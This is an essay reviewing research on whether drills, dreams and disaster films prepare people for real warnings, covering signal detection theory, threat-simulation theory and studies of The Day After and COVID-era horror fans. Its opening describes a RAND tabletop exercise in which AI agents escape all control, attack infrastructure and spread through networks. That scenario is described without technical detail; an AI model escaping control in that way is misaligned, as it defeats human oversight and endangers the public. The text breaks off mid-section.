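# Whether Fiction, Drills and Scenario Exercises Prepare People for Real AI Warnings

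## How rehearsal could change the response to a warning

Schools hold earthquake drills, companies send fake phishing emails to their own staff, government officials sit round a table to work through an invented hurricane, and films show large cities being destroyed. Writers now also publish scenarios in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems slip out of human control and cause catastrophes, and officials and company staff act some of them out. Much of this rehearsal is based on a belief that people who have been through an imaginary catastrophe will recognise a real warning sooner, and act on it better, than people who have not. Here, a warning is any evidence or message that a real harm is near or has become more likely. Rehearsal is any earlier exposure to a simulated threat, whether someone dreams it, watches it, reads it, talks it through or practises it physically.

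*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a tabletop exercise that RAND, an American policy research organisation, ran four times over two months beginning in spring 2025. (A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion in which participants take roles and decide how to respond to an unfolding fictional crisis.) The players, who included serving and former US officials, acted as the president's senior national security advisers. They first faced a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and utilities that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody could tell them who was behind it. One week later in game time, they learned that the attack had come from AI agents (programs that pursue tasks on their own), which had escaped all control and were spreading through the world's networks.

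Suppose one of those officials is back at work some months later when a short report comes in. Controllers at two water plants have restarted at odd hours, and a contractor suspects an AI agent. This could be the start of a real AI incident, but it could also be a botched software update, a criminal gang, or a test that someone forgot to announce, and no facilitator will reveal the answer. Having played the game might help the official spot a pattern that a colleague who never played would miss, or it might make every glitch look like a rogue AI. The official might also remember that last time it was only a game, and wait. Or the official might fully believe the report but see little point in acting, since many of the RAND players thought existing capabilities would not be enough. *Infinite Potential* does not show which of these responses is likely, because Smith and colleagues recorded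 what players discussed in the room, not what they did in any later event.

### The steps between a warning and an action

People go through several steps before they act on a warning, and rehearsal could help or harm at each one. Mileti and Sorensen (1990), in *Communication of Emergency Public Warnings*, reviewed more than 200 studies of disaster warnings for the US Federal Emergency Management Agency and arranged the findings around a rough sequence. People have to receive the warning, understand it, believe it, see that it concerns them, choose what to do, and do it. Understanding here means attaching some meaning to the warning, right or wrong, so one person who hears a flood warning may picture a wall of water while another pictures ankle-deep water. Choosing and acting are separate steps because a family may decide to leave but then stay if their pet is missing.

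People sometimes skip steps in the sequence. Mileti and Sorensen give the example of a teenager who evacuates to miss school and party with friends, without believing anything in particular about the hazard. They also concede that no single study had measured the whole sequence, so it is best treated as a hypothesis that fits many partial findings.

At each step in responding to a warning, nearly everyone seeks confirmation by turning on the news, calling a relative or watching what the neighbours are doing. According to Mileti and Sorensen, this is people's first response, and perhaps their second and third. The National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018) treats the delay between a warning and protective action as something to measure in its own right, and much of the research it reviews aims to shorten that delay. The only visible effect of a successful rehearsal might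 be a shorter delay.

In *The Protective Action Decision Model*, Lindell and Perry (2012) describe how people check a warning as a series of questions: Is there a real threat that deserves attention? Do I need to protect myself? What could I do? Which option is best? Do I have to act now? Anyone who cannot answer one of these looks for more information, and if the situation stays ambiguous, the search can continue until it is too late to act. The first question is easier to answer for some hazards than for others. People can see and hear a tornado, but they can easily misread the sea drawing back before a tsunami, and they cannot sense radiation at all. An early sign of an AI system out of control would probably be easy to misread, like the receding sea.

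In Lindell and Perry's account, people looking for something to do draw on their own memory, on what they see others doing, and on what they have read or heard about people doing in similar trouble. A film or written scenario could therefore help by suggesting an option they would not otherwise have thought of, though it could just as easily suggest a bad one.

The obstacles for officials are often organisational. Before the Buffalo Creek dam collapsed in West Virginia, the mining company that had created the reservoir did not see raising the alarm as its job, and no timely alert reached the officials who could have warned the public. At Mount St. Helens, emergency agencies struggled to interpret raw data on tremors and ash plumes, and meanwhile neglected some of their duties, including warning people. Mileti and Sorensen, who describe both cases, recommend plans that settle in advance who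 decides and who calls whom, and they think drills are especially useful where organisations do not normally talk to each other. An exercise could improve an official's response to the water-plant report just by giving them the right telephone number, even if it did not make the threat more vivid.

### Telling real warnings from harmless ones

The larger hopes for rehearsal are about whether people will believe a warning. Detection means judging correctly whether a warning is real, and response is what a person or institution does after judging it real. Psychologists' standard method for analysing detection is signal detection theory, which Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) explain step by step in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*.

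Each report makes the official suspicious to some degree. Real warnings arouse more suspicion on average than harmless reports, but the two overlap because some real warnings look routine and some software updates look alarming. The official therefore needs a threshold, a level of suspicion above which to treat a report as real. Harmless reports above the threshold are false alarms, and real warnings below it are misses. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is separate from the threshold and describes how well the official tells the two kinds of report apart. It is how much more suspicion real warnings arouse on average than harmless reports do, measured in standard deviations. A d′ of zero means the official cannot tell them apart.

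In a hypothetical set of 1,000 reports, 10 are real warnings. An official's suspicion follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 0 for harmless reports and 1.5 for real warnings, which gives a d′ of 1.5. With a threshold of 2.0, the official gets about 23 false alarms, because 2.28% of the 990 harmless reports exceed it. The threshold is only half a standard deviation above the average for real warnings, so 30.85% of them exceed it, or about 3 of the 10. The table compares this official with three others whom rehearsal has changed in different ways. All the numbers are illustrative.

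| Effect of rehearsal | d′ | Threshold | Real warnings caught, of 10 | False alarms, of 990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 2.0 | about 3 | about 23 |
| More easily alarmed | 1.5 | 1.0 | about 7 | about 157 |
| More skilled | 2.5 | 2.0 | about 7 | about 23 |
| Complacent | 1.5 | 2.5 | fewer than 2 | about 6 |

The easily alarmed official and the skilled one catch the same seven real warnings, so both rehearsals would look successful to anyone who counted only catches. But rehearsal made the easily alarmed official more willing to raise an alarm without improving their ability to tell real warnings from harmless ones, so they raise many more false alarms. About one in 24 of their alarms is right, compared with about one in four of the skilled official's.

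A lower threshold is sometimes reasonable, though. To catch four more real warnings, 157 false alarms may be acceptable if each leads only to a phone call to the water plant, but not if each cuts off a city's water. Stanislaw and Todorov describe how radiologists handled a similar problem after learning that their disagreements about the same X-ray came partly from using different thresholds. They began reading every image with a low threshold, then rereading the suspicious ones with a high one. The confirmation people seek after a disaster warning can work in much the same way, if there is time.

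Complacency means a raised threshold, or less care, after simulated threats that were repeated or survived. This is the worry about crying wolf, though Mileti and Sorensen found little evidence of it in disaster warnings. In the example, the complacent official catches about half as many real warnings as before rehearsal, but would find the decline surprisingly hard to notice. Mistakes fall from about 30 to about 15 in 1,000 reports, because the false alarms avoided far outnumber the extra misses. The share of reports judged correctly rises from 97% to 98.5%. An official who ignored every report would reach 99%, so overall accuracy is close to useless as a measure of preparedness when real warnings are this rare.

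Misinformation researchers have tested most directly whether practice on simulated threats can raise d′ and not just move the threshold, but they have not settled the question. Psychological "inoculation" against misinformation exposes people to examples of manipulation, usually in a short game or video, before they judge real and false news. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*. They found that people became better at telling reliable news from unreliable news without becoming more suspicious of news in general. Other analyses of such games found that players became readier to reject true and false items alike. Part of the disagreement is about measurement. Philip Higham, a psychologist at the University of Southampton, argues that the usual score,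 the gap between average ratings of true and false items, shifts with people's thresholds, so researchers can see an improvement in judgement where there is none.

One result suggests that rehearsal might work better with feedback. *Feedback exercises boost discernment of misinformation for gamified inoculation interventions* (Leder, Schellinger and Maertens, 2024) reports better discernment when exercises with feedback accompany the games. Such feedback requires harmless examples as well as dangerous ones, and disaster rehearsals rarely include harmless ones. In all four of RAND's runs, the catastrophe was real within the fiction. Players could practise asking who had attacked and what to do about it, but not examining an alarming report and correctly dismissing it.

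### Fatalism and efficacy

An official can recognize every real warning and still do nothing. One reason is fatalism, the belief that the threat is real but that nothing one does will matter, which does most of its damage after the official believes a warning. Suppose that before rehearsal an official recognizes 3 real warnings and has a 50% chance of acting on each, so an average of 1.5 lead to action. If rehearsal raises the number recognized to 7 and the chance of acting stays the same, the average rises to 3.5. But if rehearsal also convinces the official that resistance is hopeless, and the chance of acting drops to 20%, the average is only 1.4, slightly lower than before rehearsal.

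Skill, complacency and fatalism are separate predictions about what rehearsal does, and more than one can hold for the same person. The arithmetic above may understate the harm fatalism does. In Mileti and Sorensen's review, people with a fatalistic outlook were also less likely to hear a warning at all, apparently because they were slower to notice cues and seek one out.

Communication researcher Kim Witte introduced the extended parallel process model in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992) to explain why frightened people sometimes do nothing. *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) describes how people appraise a frightening message in two stages. They first judge how serious the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If the threat seems low, they stop there. Witte's example is radon, a gas that collects in houses and causes lung cancer. Tests were cheap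 and experts were worried, but householders assumed their own levels were lower than average and mostly ignored the risk.

If the threat does seem serious, people go on to consider efficacy, the belief that an available action works and that they are able to take it. They try to control the danger as long as efficacy outweighs threat. Once threat outweighs efficacy, which Witte calls the critical point, they try to control their fear instead, by denying the danger, avoiding the subject or turning against the message. The model implies that if an audience has only moderate confidence in what it can do, making an AI disaster scenario more frightening prompts more action up to the critical point and less beyond it. Witte acknowledged in 1995 that the critical point was still unexplored, and experiments on frightening messages have since supported only parts of the model. But its emphasis on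 efficacy fits a French poll that Witte quotes, taken close to two nuclear sites after the Chernobyl accident. In that poll, 11% wanted information about the risk of an accident and 40% wanted to know about measures to protect the public.

The model's treatment of protest applies poorly to AI. Witte treats angry protest by people who live beside a reactor as a way of controlling fear. But hardly any private citizen could contain a rogue AI agent, and pressing a government or a company to act may be the most useful thing they can do. A researcher who scored protest as avoidance would get the direction of the effect wrong.

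Officials have more options, but many of the RAND players thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to AI agents that had already spread so far. On Witte's account, an exercise that ended with that conclusion would encourage people to stop thinking about the subject. The players also found steps worth taking regardless of who was behind the attack, such as hardening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating suspect data centres. It matters a good deal whether they came away with the pessimism or with these steps, and a transcript of the discussion would not show which.

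### What a study can measure

Researchers measure different outcomes after a rehearsal, and which outcome they measure matters more than the size of any effect. The outcomes, ranked from weakest to strongest evidence of preparedness, are stated concern, knowledge, performance in another exercise, and behaviour in a real event. This ranking applies to each of the nine cases that follow, from threatening dreams to the AI incidents of 2026.

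Stated concern ranks lowest because it predicts action inconsistently. According to Lindell and Perry, most studies of natural hazards find that people who perceive more risk are more likely to protect themselves, but several find no relation. *Risk Communication Emergency Response Preparedness* draws on telephone surveys of 400 residents of a petrochemical town in each of four years between 1995 and 2012. Residents' opinions of the protective actions and their beliefs about what others expected predicted whether they intended to shelter indoors during a chemical release, but how threatening they found the release did not. These were only intentions, and Lindell and Perry point to many cases of people who wanted to evacuate but had no safe place to go or no safe road to get there.

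Knowledge helps more, since people who know the hazard and the right response do react better to warnings, but it is hard to get that knowledge to them. Mileti and Sorensen looked at studies of brochures, mailings and similar campaigns. Some studies showed a better response to warnings, some a worse one and some no change, and Mileti and Sorensen could not tell whether the campaigns or the research methods explained the mixed results.

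Testing people in a second exercise at least requires them to act. Researchers can also mix harmless reports with dangerous ones, which lets them measure how well people tell the two apart separately from how much evidence they need before they respond. But participants usually know they are in an exercise, and the second is often much like the first. It remains unclear whether the learning transfers, meaning that people use what they learned in rehearsal during a real event that differs from it.

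Only a real event can show whether rehearsal changes how people respond to a real warning, but real events are poor experiments. People who attend drills may already have been more careful than their neighbours. After a disaster, researchers can also see who caught the warning and who missed it, but not how often the same people raise false alarms. An official who correctly sounds the alarm about the water plants may have excellent judgement or may just raise alarms often.

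## Dreams about threats

In 2000 the Finnish researcher Antti Revonsuo proposed that humans evolved to dream because dreaming let their ancestors practise for danger. According to his threat simulation theory, a sleeper who flees an attacker in a dream wakes up unharmed and a little better prepared for a real one. Some people claim that frightening fiction works the same way. If Revonsuo is right, simulated danger can improve real responses without any teacher, plan or debriefing.

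Revonsuo claims that dreams contain more threats, and more serious ones, than waking life. He thinks real danger sets off more of these dreams, because the sleeping brain keeps returning to the memories with the strongest negative emotions. The dream seems real while it lasts, and the dreamer responds much as they would when awake, by running, hiding or fighting back. Revonsuo concludes that this practice makes people better at recognising and avoiding threats, even if they forget the dream. His evidence for this comes from people who were awake. Athletes improve by rehearsing movements in their heads, and patients with amnesia can learn skills in training sessions they do not remember.

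Revonsuo also accepted that dreaming may no longer help people as it helped early humans, as Malcolm-Smith notes in *Testing Revonsuo's Threat Simulation Theory of dreaming* (2005). The theory could therefore be right about human evolution even if nightmares don't help anyone now.

### Counting the threats

Revonsuo and his doctoral student Katja Valli developed the Dream Threat Scale to measure how much danger dreams contain. At least two judges separately read each written dream report and mark every event that would endanger someone's well-being, belongings or territory if it really happened, as well as anything the dreamer merely felt to be dangerous. They then code each threat they agree on under eight headings: the kind of event, whom it threatens, how severe it is, whether the dreamer takes part, how the dreamer reacts, how it ends, what the dreamer loses, and whether the threat probably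 came from personal life, the media or fiction. If a dreamer hides from a burglar and then an alarm clock wakes them, the judges would record a reasonable reaction and an unknown ending.

Revonsuo and Valli (2000), in *Dreaming and consciousness*, applied the scale to 592 dreams from 52 Finnish students and found at least one threat in about two thirds of them. Valli, Lenasdotter and colleagues (2007), in *A test of the threat simulation theory*, found even more in Swedish students' dreams, using different judges. Valli (2008), in *Threat Simulation*, brings these results together with those of three other studies.

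| Dreamers | People | Dream reports | Reports with a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish students, first study | 52 | 592 | 66% |
| Swedish students | 50 | 248 | 77% |
| Finnish students, later study | 39 | 419 | 73% |
| Kurdish children, severe trauma | 64 | 331 | 80% |
| Kurdish children, less trauma | 53 | 216 | 56% |
| Finnish children | 70 | 216 | 31% |
| Palestinian children, trauma | 235 | 986 | 59% |
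| Palestinian children, no trauma | 121 | 362 | 48% |

The students in the later Finnish study also kept daily logs, and only 15% of these contained a threat. The average dream report contained more than six times as many threats as the average log, but it was also longer, at 145 words compared with 52. Per word, the dream reports contained only about 2.4 times as many threats. People may also be more likely to remember a frightening dream than a dull one.

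The children's results fit the claim that real danger produces more threatening dreams. The widest gap is partly misleading, though, because the Finnish children were about three years younger than the Kurdish children and wrote much shorter reports than the severely traumatised group. The two Palestinian groups were more alike, and their results differed by only 11 percentage points.

Bradshaw, Lafrenière and colleagues (2016), in *Threats in Dreams*, looked for the same pattern in 80 Canadian students. Those who recorded more threats during the day also had more in their dreams that night, with a correlation of 0.41. Bradshaw and colleagues point out that the same result would be expected if dreams simply continue the day's concerns without training people.

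### The dispute over realistic practice

Critics accept that dreams are often unpleasant but doubt that they provide much useful practice. Susan Malcolm-Smith and Mark Solms collected people's most recent dreams and found that 21% contained a physical threat to the dreamer, but only 8.48% contained a realistic one. Many of the other threats were fantastical, such as a kitten clawing the dreamer to death.

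Antonio Zadra and colleagues studied 212 recurrent dreams, which should fit the theory well because practice requires repetition. According to Sleep Education's summary, 66% contained at least one threat. But Bradshaw and colleagues report that fewer than 2% met all of the theory's predictions.

In her 2005 thesis, Malcolm-Smith compared people in the Western Cape of South Africa, where violent crime was common, with people in a medium-threat area of the United States and in peaceful North Wales. The theory predicts the most dream threats in South Africa, but the Welsh participants reported significantly more physical threats that were realistic. Dreamers in all three places rarely escaped the threats. Most people who had recently been through a life-threatening event did not report dreaming about it, and positive events appeared in dreams as often as dangerous ones.

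Revonsuo and Valli (2008), in *How to test the threat-simulation theory*, replied that much of the disagreement arose because researchers interpreted the theory differently and so tested it differently. Their scale counts failures and minor mishaps as threats, as well as mortal danger. Valli defends this broad definition by arguing that the brain's threat simulation system can be more or less active. The system should produce fewer and milder threats in safe surroundings, and be fully active only in people who have faced frequent danger all their lives.

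The reply is right that definitions explain a good deal. Valli's students had roughly one life-threatening event for every three or four dreams, which is not far from the critics' 21%. But the reply also makes the theory harder to refute, because almost any number of dream threats is compatible with some level of activity. The better test is whether endangered people have more threatening dreams than safe people, and the Kurdish and South African results conflict on this. Neither result is decisive, because Malcolm-Smith relied on one remembered dream from each person, which is weaker evidence than a diary, and most of the judges who coded the diaries in Valli's thesis knew what the theory predicted.

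Valli's own figures also show that the practice is uneven. In the first two student studies, when judges could code what the dreamer did, the action was sensible in more than 90% of cases. But in 40% to 46% of threats, the dreamer did nothing, could do nothing or did not report a reaction. Across all three student samples, the feared event happened in full in 37% to 54% of cases, and the dreamer's side averted it in only 22% to 32%. Threats ended well more often when the dreamer took an active part, but the same dreaming brain produced both the action and its success.

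The psychologist G. William Domhoff rejects the idea that dreaming has any function. In *Are dreams social simulations?*, Domhoff and Schneider (2018) describe dreaming as an intensified form of mind-wandering and an accidental by-product of how the human brain evolved. On this view, a student's dream about failing is just a continuation of their waking worry. They point out that children do not dream as often as adults until they are 9 to 11, which is late for a system that is supposed to teach survival. People also go on dreaming about dead relatives for decades, which does not obviously prepare them for any future event. Domhoff and Schneider mainly criticize a related theory that dreams rehearse social life, but they also doubt that people learn skills in dreams without noticing and transfer them to waking life, and Revonsuo's theory depends on both.

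### Measuring people after they wake

Revonsuo and Domhoff disagree about whether dreaming helps, and the content of dreams cannot settle the question. Valli estimates that young adults face almost 1,700 threatening events a year in REM (rapid eye movement) sleep, the stage in which people dream most reliably. That would be a lot of practice, but the count does not show that anyone learned from it. In their own review, *The threat simulation theory in light of recent empirical evidence* (2009), Valli and Revonsuo conclude that the theory has strong support. However, their evidence is mostly about dream content, and they leave the link between dreamed threats and waking performance for future research.

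In the best-known study comparing dreams with a waking outcome, *Will students pass a competitive exam that they failed in their dreams?* (2014), Arnulf, Grosliere and colleagues surveyed 2,324 French students who had just sat the entrance exam for medical school, and 719 replied. In 78% of the dreams about the exam, something went wrong, such as arriving late or forgetting the answers. Students who had dreamed about the exam the night before got better grades, as did those who had dreamed about it more often during the term. The correlation between grades and how often students dreamed about the exam during the term was 0.1, so dream frequency accounted for about 1% of the variation in grades.

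The dreams could have caused some of this small difference, but there is good reason to doubt it. Students filled in the questionnaire at the end of the exam day and had to remember dreams from a whole term, according to Jarrett's *Does dreaming of exam failure affect your real-life chances of success?* (2014). Past achievement predicted grades far better. Whether students dreamed of disaster or success also made no difference, which is hard to explain with a theory about threats. Arnulf suggested to CNRS News that the dreams helped by reducing anxiety, but Jarrett reports that the researchers found no link between anxiety and grades.

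Good students may simply remember more dreams. Yu (2016), in *Can students' dream experiences reflect their performance in public examinations?*, studied 668 school leavers in Hong Kong and found that those with more frequent and vivid dreams did slightly better in exams. The link held after Yu accounted for personality and earlier exam results, and it did not depend on dreaming about exams. Yu also cites a 1972 study of Nigerian pupils in which marginal students were more likely to report exam dreams than good or poor students.

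*Fear in dreams and in wakefulness* (Sterpenich, Perogamvros and colleagues, 2019) measured reactions to threat more directly. For about a week, 89 volunteers recorded the emotions in their dreams. They then looked at unpleasant and neutral images in a brain scanner. Those whose dreams contained more fear, relative to social emotions such as embarrassment, responded less strongly to the unpleasant images in the amygdala and insula, two regions involved in fear. Their pupils also widened less. Sterpenich and colleagues warn that the dreams may not be the cause, since people who suppress fear during the day may have more of it in their dreams.

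Even if fearful dreams did cause the weaker reactions, it is unclear whether that would be an improvement. A smaller response to a frightening image might reflect composure or complacency. The volunteers did not have to tell real warnings from harmless ones, so the scans cannot show whether they had better judgement or a higher threshold for alarm. *Testing affect regulation theories of dreaming* (Baber, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) examined whether people feel better on the morning after a fearful dream, but mood has a similar limitation as a measure, because someone can feel calmer without being any better at noticing danger.

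The closest test of the theory so far used the kind of video game that Valli and Revonsuo had suggested. Brandão, Scott and colleagues (2026), in *Dream content and slow waves benefit prey against predator*, had 15 pairs of people play a shooting game for 45 minutes, take a nap and play again. One player in each pair was a predator with a shotgun, and the other was unarmed prey who had to collect medical kits without getting killed. Ten of the prey had dreams to analyse, and the more closely a dream related to the game, the more that player's score rose after the nap. The correlation was very strong, at 0.86. The six predators who dreamed showed no such link.

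In this experiment the dreams did come before the improvement, so they could have caused it. But ten people are very few, and players who were more absorbed in the game might both have dreamed about it and learned it faster. The experiment also had no comparison group that stayed awake and thought about the game. Overall scores did not rise significantly for either role. The only clear change among the prey was in how many kits they collected, which suggests that some of them were learning their way around the map rather than how to avoid an attacker. Players also returned to the same game, so even a real benefit would not show that dream practice transfers to a different danger.

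### Dangers the dreamer has never met

An AI agent loose in a water system is unlike the threats in most dreams. In Valli's student samples, catastrophes of any kind made up 3% of threats, and threats from fiction or fantasy made up 4% to 8%. Another 21% to 33% were dangers such as wars and floods that the students probably knew from the media, so people do dream about dangers they have never faced. But Revonsuo holds that only real danger fully activates the threat-simulation system, so his theory gives little reason to expect that reading about an AI catastrophe would prompt the same kind of practice in dreams.

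A dream about an unfamiliar danger may also teach the wrong lesson. Someone who dreams of shutting down a rogue AI agent by pulling a plug has learned only that this works in the dream. In a deliberate exercise, an engineer can point out that the agent has already copied itself elsewhere. Dreams also offer very little practice with false alarms. In the one student study that reported the figure, only 6 of 581 threats were things the dreamer feared without any objective danger. If dream practice carries over into waking life, it might make people quicker to raise the alarm without making them better at telling which alarms are real.

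Repeatedly dreaming about a threat can also do harm if the dreamer never finds a way out. *Evidence for an emotional adaptive function of dreams*, which compares dreams across cultures, argues that threatening dreams help only if the fear is eventually resolved, and that nightmares lack this resolution. This resembles Witte's point about frightening messages that offer no effective action. But none of these studies measured whether bad dreams made people fatalistic about a real warning.

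None of this counts against deliberate rehearsal, which people can remember, discuss and correct. Jarrett quotes what may be the most useful detail for anyone planning an exercise, which is that some students in the French exam study said their dreams had driven them to work on gaps in their knowledge after they woke up. If that is why they did better, they benefited from remembering the rehearsal and from studying afterwards.

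## Films about pandemics, nuclear war and climate disaster

Films should be a better test than dreams of whether imaginary danger prepares people for real danger. Researchers cannot control what people dream, but they can question viewers before and after a film that shows everyone the same disaster. Films can also show people dangers they have never faced, such as a nuclear attack on Kansas. However, audiences seldom go on to face the disaster they watched. COVID-19 was an exception, because the public had already been watching films about plagues and zombies for decades.

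### Horror fans in the first weeks of COVID-19

In April 2020, about a month after the WHO declared COVID-19 a pandemic, the psychologist Coltan Scrivner and three colleagues surveyed Americans online for *Pandemic practice*, a study published the following year. The sample was 310 people after a few exclusions. The researchers suspected that frightening films let people practise managing their fear and show them how others might behave when normal life breaks down. A zombie film could do both, since its characters have to find supplies, avoid infection and decide whom to trust.

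Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that they were fans of each of ten genres. Scrivner and colleagues were interested in horror and in "prepper" genres, their term for zombie, apocalyptic and alien-invasion films combined. They included romance, comedy and other genres to disguise the survey's purpose. Participants also completed a 24-item scale of morbid curiosity, which is how much a person wants to learn about dangerous or threatening things.

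Participants rated themselves on three outcomes, again on 7-point scales. Distress meant being more depressed, anxious or irritable than usual, or sleeping badly. Positive resilience meant finding things to enjoy, feeling hopeful and being confident of getting through. Preparedness meant saying, for example, that they had known early on which items to buy and that the consequences had not surprised them. The table shows the average difference in each outcome associated with one extra point of fandom or curiosity, after adjusting for age, sex, income and personality. An asterisk marks a result that would arise by chance less than 5% of the time if there were no real link.

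| One extra point of | Distress | Positive resilience | Preparedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horror fandom | −0.10* | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| "Prepper" fandom | −0.11* | 0.05 | 0.11* |
| Morbid curiosity | −0.06 | 0.20* | 0.02 |

These differences are small. Someone who strongly agreed that they were a horror fan would score about 0.6 points lower on distress than someone who strongly disagreed, and would not feel significantly more positive or better prepared. For prepper films, the same comparison gives a difference of about 0.7 points in preparedness. With nine tests, some of the significant results could also be due to chance. Under a strict correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by nine, only the link between morbid curiosity and positive resilience would remain significant, although the link between horror and distress would come very close.

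The survey's closest measure of how often people had rehearsed for a pandemic was a question about how many pandemic films they had seen. The 72 participants who had never seen one felt less prepared for the real pandemic than those who had seen several or many, but they were no more distressed during it.

Even the feeling of readiness is hard to interpret, because participants described it after the pandemic had begun. People tend to remember having predicted whatever they now know happened, and fans of apocalyptic films have a particular reason to believe they saw the pandemic coming. Nobody checked what participants had bought or when, or whether they had taken the first reports from China more seriously than their neighbours did. The questions also could not separate good judgement from a low threshold for alarm, so someone who expects society to collapse every year would have been right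 in 2020 and scored as well prepared.

Self-selection is another possible explanation, since whatever attracts people to horror films may also keep them calm in a crisis. Scrivner and colleagues adjusted for five broad personality traits but not for sensation-seeking, which they acknowledge as a possible rival explanation, though they doubt it would make anyone better prepared. In their data, people who had seen many pandemic films were more morbidly curious than people who had seen none. In a separate survey early in the pandemic, Scrivner also found that morbidly curious people had become more interested in watching pandemic films, which suggests that a fascination with danger can lead people to the films.

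The psychologist G. Neil Martin argues in *(How) Can We Study Horror Better?* that people who watch horror films want to watch them, so studies of horror fans describe those who seek horror out, not people in general. Martin, a fan himself, also objects to treating horror as one category, since it includes both *The Silence of the Lambs* and *Night of the Living Dead*. A fan of *The Silence of the Lambs* may have learned very little about epidemics from it.

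The study's co-author John Johnson publicly claimed more than the data showed. In an announcement reproduced in ENN's *Zombie movies prepared you for the pandemic*, he said that the more films about zombies, alien invasions and apocalyptic pandemics people had seen, the better they had dealt with the real pandemic, and that such films "apparently serve as mental rehearsal". But the survey asked only about pandemic films, not zombie or alien ones, and the number people had seen was unrelated to their distress. Scrivner was more careful in PsyPost's *Horror fandom linked to reduced psychological distress amid the COVID-19 pandemic*, saying it was speculation that fans had practised managing their emotions. Scrivner also mentioned a new study of whether horror fans kept their distance and wore masks more or less often than other people, which would have come much closer to measuring a response.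 As of late 2026, no replication of the original survey appears to have been published.

To get round self-selection, researchers need to question the same people before and after they watch a film. They have done this with two well-known disaster films.

### *The Day After* and American opinion

On November 20, 1983, the American television network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about the effects of nuclear war on people in Kansas. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) puts the audience at over 80 million. Many people expected the film to turn Americans against the arms race. To test this, Crossen and colleagues telephoned random national samples just before and just after the broadcast, on the same evening, which left little time for anything else to change people's minds.

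Opinion polls did not show a large shift in policy views. According to the film historian Deron Overpeck (2012), the film produced weeks of media coverage and drew more of the public into the debate about nuclear weapons, but reports of the polls gave the impression that few people had changed their minds.

Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, argued that the polls' focus on government policy had given the misleading impression that the film had no effects. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and surveyed the same people again afterwards. The film and the controversy around it had changed how prominent nuclear war was in people's minds. People now thought they were less likely to survive a nuclear war, and had less desire to survive one. They were also less confident that their own political actions could help prevent one. Despite these reactions,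 which Schofield and Pavelchak called depressive, people were more likely than before to intend to take part in anti-nuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film.

Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman also interviewed people before and after the film for *The Political Impact of Prime-Time Television* (1985). They similarly found that people changed more in how much they thought and worried about nuclear war than in what they wanted the government to do about it.

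Schofield and Pavelchak's findings don't fit easily with Witte's model of frightening messages. The model predicts that people will start to avoid a subject when they feel more threatened and less able to do anything about it, but these viewers said they would do more. One possible reason is that the survey covered hopelessness about both surviving a nuclear war and preventing one. Viewers who decide that nobody could survive the missiles have given up on protecting themselves, but they also have a strong reason to stop anyone launching them. They may join a protest even if they think it has only a slight chance of working, because the film has convinced them that nothing could protect them after a launch. It is also possible that viewers said they would do more only because saying so took little effort.

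Many of the changes appeared across the whole sample, including people who had not watched the film. Schofield and Pavelchak attribute this to the publicity, which also reached non-viewers. If so, comparing viewers with non-viewers would miss much of the effect, which may be why the dissertation *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war* found that seeing the film made no difference. But it is also hard to attribute a change to the film when non-viewers changed too. The first new American missiles reached West Germany in the same week as the broadcast, and that alone could have made people gloomier about nuclear war.

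The dissertation found that people who felt they had more control over political events were more likely to watch *The Day After*. A researcher who surveyed viewers only afterwards would therefore have found an unusually confident group and might have concluded that the film was empowering, but the before-and-after survey suggests that confidence fell.

### Ronald Reagan's private screening

Military History Now's *The Day After* (2023) attributes a stark reversal in President Reagan's rhetoric and policy on nuclear weapons to the events of autumn 1983, including the film. If that is right, the film had far more effect through Reagan than through its 80 million other viewers.

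There is good evidence that the film affected Reagan's mood. He watched it at Camp David on October 10, nearly six weeks before the public did, and wrote in his diary that day that it was "very effective" and had left him "greatly depressed". He did not write in that entry that he had changed his mind about nuclear war, though later retellings often claim he did. He concluded that the country had to do all it could to have a deterrent, which was already his policy, and to see that there was never a nuclear war.

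Reagan's dislike of nuclear weapons also predated the film. According to Military History Now, he privately wanted to abolish them, and his staff kept this quiet. In March 1983, seven months before the screening, he had publicly called for defences that would make nuclear missiles obsolete. Nicholas Meyer, the film's director, confirmed in 2010 that a telegram in which Reagan supposedly told him the film had played a part in later arms control was a myth.

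The film's influence is hard to separate from that of other events that autumn. In September a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer correctly treated the report as a false alarm. In November NATO held a war game called Able Archer, and some Soviet forces went on alert in case it was cover for a real attack. Historians still disagree about how alarmed Moscow was, but the episode shows that one side's drill can look to the other like a warning of attack. Reagan also received a briefing on the actual American plan for nuclear war. He recalled in his memoirs that the sequence of events in such briefings resembled the film in several ways.

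That recollection is probably the best evidence that the film had any influence. It suggests that the film gave Reagan a picture of what the plan would mean for an American town, and that he still had it in mind when the officers explained the plan to him. This would be a modest form of transfer from a drama to a real decision. It would not show that the film reversed a policy, since Reagan, with the same convictions, might have softened his language in January 1984 after the briefing and the Soviet alarm even without the film.

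### *The Day After Tomorrow* in Norwich

Twenty years later, a Hollywood film gave researchers a better chance to survey viewers before they went in. In *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), melting ice shuts down the Atlantic current that keeps the north warm, and a new ice age arrives within days. For *Does tomorrow ever come?* (2006), Lowe, Brown and colleagues approached people who had just bought tickets at a cinema in Norwich, England. They filled in one questionnaire before the film and an almost identical one in the foyer afterwards. Of the 404 people who started, 301 completed both.

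Self-selection was less of a worry here than with horror fans. About three quarters of the audience had come because they liked the trailer, and only 5% because they were interested in climate or environmental films. They did absorb the plot, since 83% could name fresh water flowing into the North Atlantic as the cause of the disaster. (Another 7% blamed scientists drilling in the Atlantic.)

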